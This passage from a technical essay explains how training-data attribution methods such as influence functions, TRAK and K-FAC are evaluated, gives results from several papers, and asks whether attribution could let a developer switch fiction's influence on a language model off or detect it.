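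Removing these sentences had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy on 3,221 facts that had enough support in Wikipedia fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. The second model could evidently still reach many of the answers in other ways. It also got some facts right that the first model had got wrong. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, it could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

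For each fact that only the first model knew, the researchers then ranked the training sentences by influence and checked whether the top ten mentioned both names. At best, 26 per cent did. With K-FAC, 66 per cent mentioned only one. Another model, trained on a different corpus, reached 35 per cent. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86 per cent for phrases such as "there are few cars".

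A sentence about Warsaw alone may still have affected the model's answer, so these low figures do not prove that the rankings were wrong. But they mean that a user looking for the text that states a fact will often find something else.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts, which the model could have learned only from known documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about made-up functions and rules. For a fact with N supporting documents, they measured the share of those documents that an attribution method ranked in its top N.

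The task became much harder when more documents repeated the same fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that a method called TRAK found fell from about 90 per cent to under 10, and the share that the refined version of K-FAC found fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that were worded like the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names. Influence methods would probably struggle for the same reasons with a famous fictional detail such as Sherlock Holmes's address, which appears in novels, reviews and travel guides.

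Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its gradient under the usual loss is

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss,

where the log-odds loss is −ln(p/(1 − p)). At a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore count for very little, and averaging over a whole document buries them further. Using the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

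They also removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. For TRAK, factual accuracy fell by 8 per cent with the older scores and 40 per cent with the improved ones. For the refined K-FAC, it fell by 30 per cent with the older scores and 46 per cent with the improved ones.

### The linear datamodeling score

The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining. The tester removes a random set of texts S, retrains the model and records how the loss on an answer changes. After repeating this for many sets, the tester compares the true changes with predictions made by adding up the scores of the removed texts:

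predicted change(S) = Σ score(z) for every text z in S,

linear datamodeling score = rank correlation between the predicted and true changes.

Here score(z) is the change that the method predicts from removing z alone. The result is 1 if the predictions put the sets in exactly the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than chance. The result depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method that predicted changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when the true changes were 1, 2 and 3 would still score 1.

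Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, and removed a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples at a time. Their exact method scored 0.97, while the older methods they tested did no better than guessing. The exact method needs one backward pass through training for each answer. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method designed to need less computation, in which each pass covers a mixture of answers. The table gives the paper's results for 500 answers from a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on children's stories, and for 500 predictions from an image classifier.

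| Model | Method | Backward passes | Score, 1% of examples removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Exact | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Language model | SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Language model | SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Image classifier | Exact | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Image classifier | SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Image classifier | SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

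The exact scores for language models cover only fine-tuning. The smaller model had 2,048 fine-tuning examples of 512 tokens each, about a million tokens, and Chen and colleagues did not trace anything it had learned earlier. Both papers also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so only the choice of texts could change the result. A model learns most of what it gets from novels during pretraining, where an exact calculation for each answer would take several times as much compute as the original training run.

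### Adding up a whole source

Estimating the influence of all fiction at once is no harder than estimating that of one text, because the formula lets the developer add the gradients first:

Σ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z).

*TiKMiX* uses a method of this kind to measure the influence of entire collections and adjust the mixture of pretraining text. The scores can be inaccurate for a large change such as removing all fiction, because each score describes a small change to a model that has trained on everything.

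The effects of leaving out sources one at a time may not add up to the effect of leaving them all out together. Suppose ten novels contain the same claim, and a model trained on k of them repeats it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. With all ten, the probability is 0.999. Leaving out any one novel lowers it by about 0.001, so the ten effects add up to about 0.01. Leaving out all ten lowers it to zero, a fall about a hundred times as large. The sum can also be too high. If a model can work out the date of a wedding only by combining two reviews, removing either review loses the date, and adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

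Ilyas and Engstrom found that the exact method's scores declined as they removed up to 20 per cent of the examples. Creative writing made up a much smaller share of Wettig and colleagues' web corpus, so the amount removed might not be a problem. But removing a whole genre leaves far fewer similar texts behind than removing the same amount of text at random. The linear datamodeling score uses random sets, so it doesn't test the removal of a whole genre.

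*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence scores to find sentences that help a model learn grammar, and trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the results as showing that removing the most influential sentences did more damage than removing the same number at random. But the paper warns that the scores may not predict the size of the effect, and may miss redundancy that appears only when the entire group is gone.

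Some researchers try to model these interactions. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) estimates the combined influence of two texts by adding their individual influences, with the second adjusted for how the texts are related. *Datamodels* (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the data and uses the results to learn to predict the outcome of training on any subset. This worked in two applications where the subsets were not random, although the paper notes that this is not guaranteed. None of these tests compared the summed influence of a source as large as fiction with the effect of pretraining a language model without it. Until someone makes that comparison, a summed score is better evidence that fiction affected an answer than of how much it did.

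### Using attribution as a switch

An influence estimate could in principle become a switch. The same approximation that predicts a change in loss also predicts how the weights would change if fiction (F) were left out of n training texts:

weights without fiction ≈ current weights + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z) for every z in F.

The developer could save this change as a file and apply it whenever a user turned fiction off. The result would be only as good as the estimate, which is least reliable for large, repetitive sources. A relearning test might also show that much of the fiction was still in the weights. A related method from 2024, datamodel matching, uses attribution to predict the outputs of a model retrained without certain examples, then fine-tunes the original model to match those predictions. The tests used image classifiers and small sets of examples to forget, so the results are weak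 evidence that the method could remove a genre from a language model.

Another possibility is to leave the weights alone and predict what the retrained reference would have written. The exact method would require at least one backward pass per token. If each pass takes as much compute as three training runs, a 450-token answer would take at least as much as 1,350 training runs. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes doing most of the computation in advance. The developer stores extra information during training, and the software later uses it to predict what the model would have written if any chosen subset of the training data had been left out. For an error of ε, the overhead in training, storage and use grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error makes the overhead about four times as large. The proof depends on an assumption called stability, which Gunn checked in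 a minimal set of experiments with a tiny model, microgpt.

If Gunn's method worked at scale, it would come closer than any other form of attribution to switching sources off. A user of a hosted model could choose which sources to exclude after training and see roughly what a model retrained without them would have produced. The information the method stores would still depend on the novels, so anyone who had it could turn fiction back on.

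An easier approach is to block any answer that traces back to fiction. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to inform users after the model has finished writing, and did not test it as a filter. As a filter, it would block harmless sentences that happen to appear in a novel and miss fictional details that the model had paraphrased. After blocking the sentence about H. F., the software would have to have the model generate another answer, and the same weights might produce "a tradesman near Aldgate left an account of the epidemic".

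Steerling can suppress a concept while it writes. The software pushes the model's internal vectors away from the concept and lowers the score of each token associated with it:

new score = old score − s × max(0, association with the concept),

where s sets the strength. Guide Labs gives the example of academic and commercial publishing, where the method lowers the scores of words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin". Without the maximum, it would also raise the scores of unrelated words like "problem". Suppressing a concept such as novels would therefore make the model less likely to mention novels. It would do little about an answer that presents H. F. as a real person, since nothing in that answer is about fiction.

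In all these cases, measuring fiction's influence does not change the model's weights. An editor who learns that a novel made an answer more likely can discard that answer, but the model still contains what it learned from the novel when it generates the next one.

Attribution could still help a developer improve a switch. If a model with fiction turned off describes H. F. as a real diarist, a search of the non-fiction source might find the mistaken website, or a copy of Defoe's novel labelled as history. The developer could correct the label before the next training run. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) shows that influence scores can find mislabelled images of handwritten digits, but in that task a wrong label directly raises the loss. A wrong genre label has no such effect in ordinary pretraining, so the developer would have to trace a suspicious answer back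 to the text.
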